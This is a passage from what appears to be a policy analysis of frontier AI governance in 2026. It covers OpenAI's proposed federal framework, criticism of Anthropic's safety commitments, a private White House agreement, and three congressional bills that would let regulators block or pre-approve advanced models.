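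Even with a better measure, each company would need a way to know whether the others were reporting honestly. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also face antitrust challenges. Both problems are easier to solve with a government involved, and OpenAI has also asked for legislation. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Large developers have usually preferred rules that they could already meet. OpenAI's November proposal differs because it could stop the company from building something it wants to build, although it would not affect any product now on sale.

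On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

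Anthropic's case for carrying on has not changed since February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also been among the most prominent people calling for the whole industry to slow down. These positions are consistent, but they leave the company competing as long as nobody else agrees to stop. The statement also singled out the developer whose safety framework had scored highest in the 2025 grading by Stelling and colleagues. A company that makes demanding promises is easier to accuse of breaking them, so its competitors may learn to promise less.

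Smaller developers have a different complaint about competition. In August the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a separate voluntary framework for frontier models, and the government kept its rules private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs were unhappy about this. A company that attended the meeting can prepare for rules that its smaller rivals have never seen. A published law would at least let everyone read the same rules, though large companies would still find it cheaper to comply.

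### Who may stop a release

The day before the accord, OpenAI voluntarily halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Published accounts of the accord mention no duty to halt a model over such concerns. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the company may apparently release the model in the meantime.

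Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
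| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside the companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A power to block models and a requirement for approval differ most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose developers finish 30 advanced models in a year and the regulator can examine only ten. If it can only block models, the other 20 go on sale unexamined, including any that are dangerous. If every model needs approval, officials must either approve the other 20 without looking closely or make them wait, which delays useful products and favours companies that can afford the delay.

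The FRONTIER Act would avoid locking in standards that might soon be out of date, but developers would have little idea in advance what could get a model blocked. The SAFE AI Act deals with verification most directly, because government evaluators would not be paid by the company they evaluate. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

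People who distrust the government with this power can point to June 2026, when officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing any criteria. A statute could require officials to give reasons and let developers appeal. Democrats will lead the Congress that meets in January 2027, but they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact a bill. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, although Reuters had quoted him earlier that month as saying that he did not mind guardrails.
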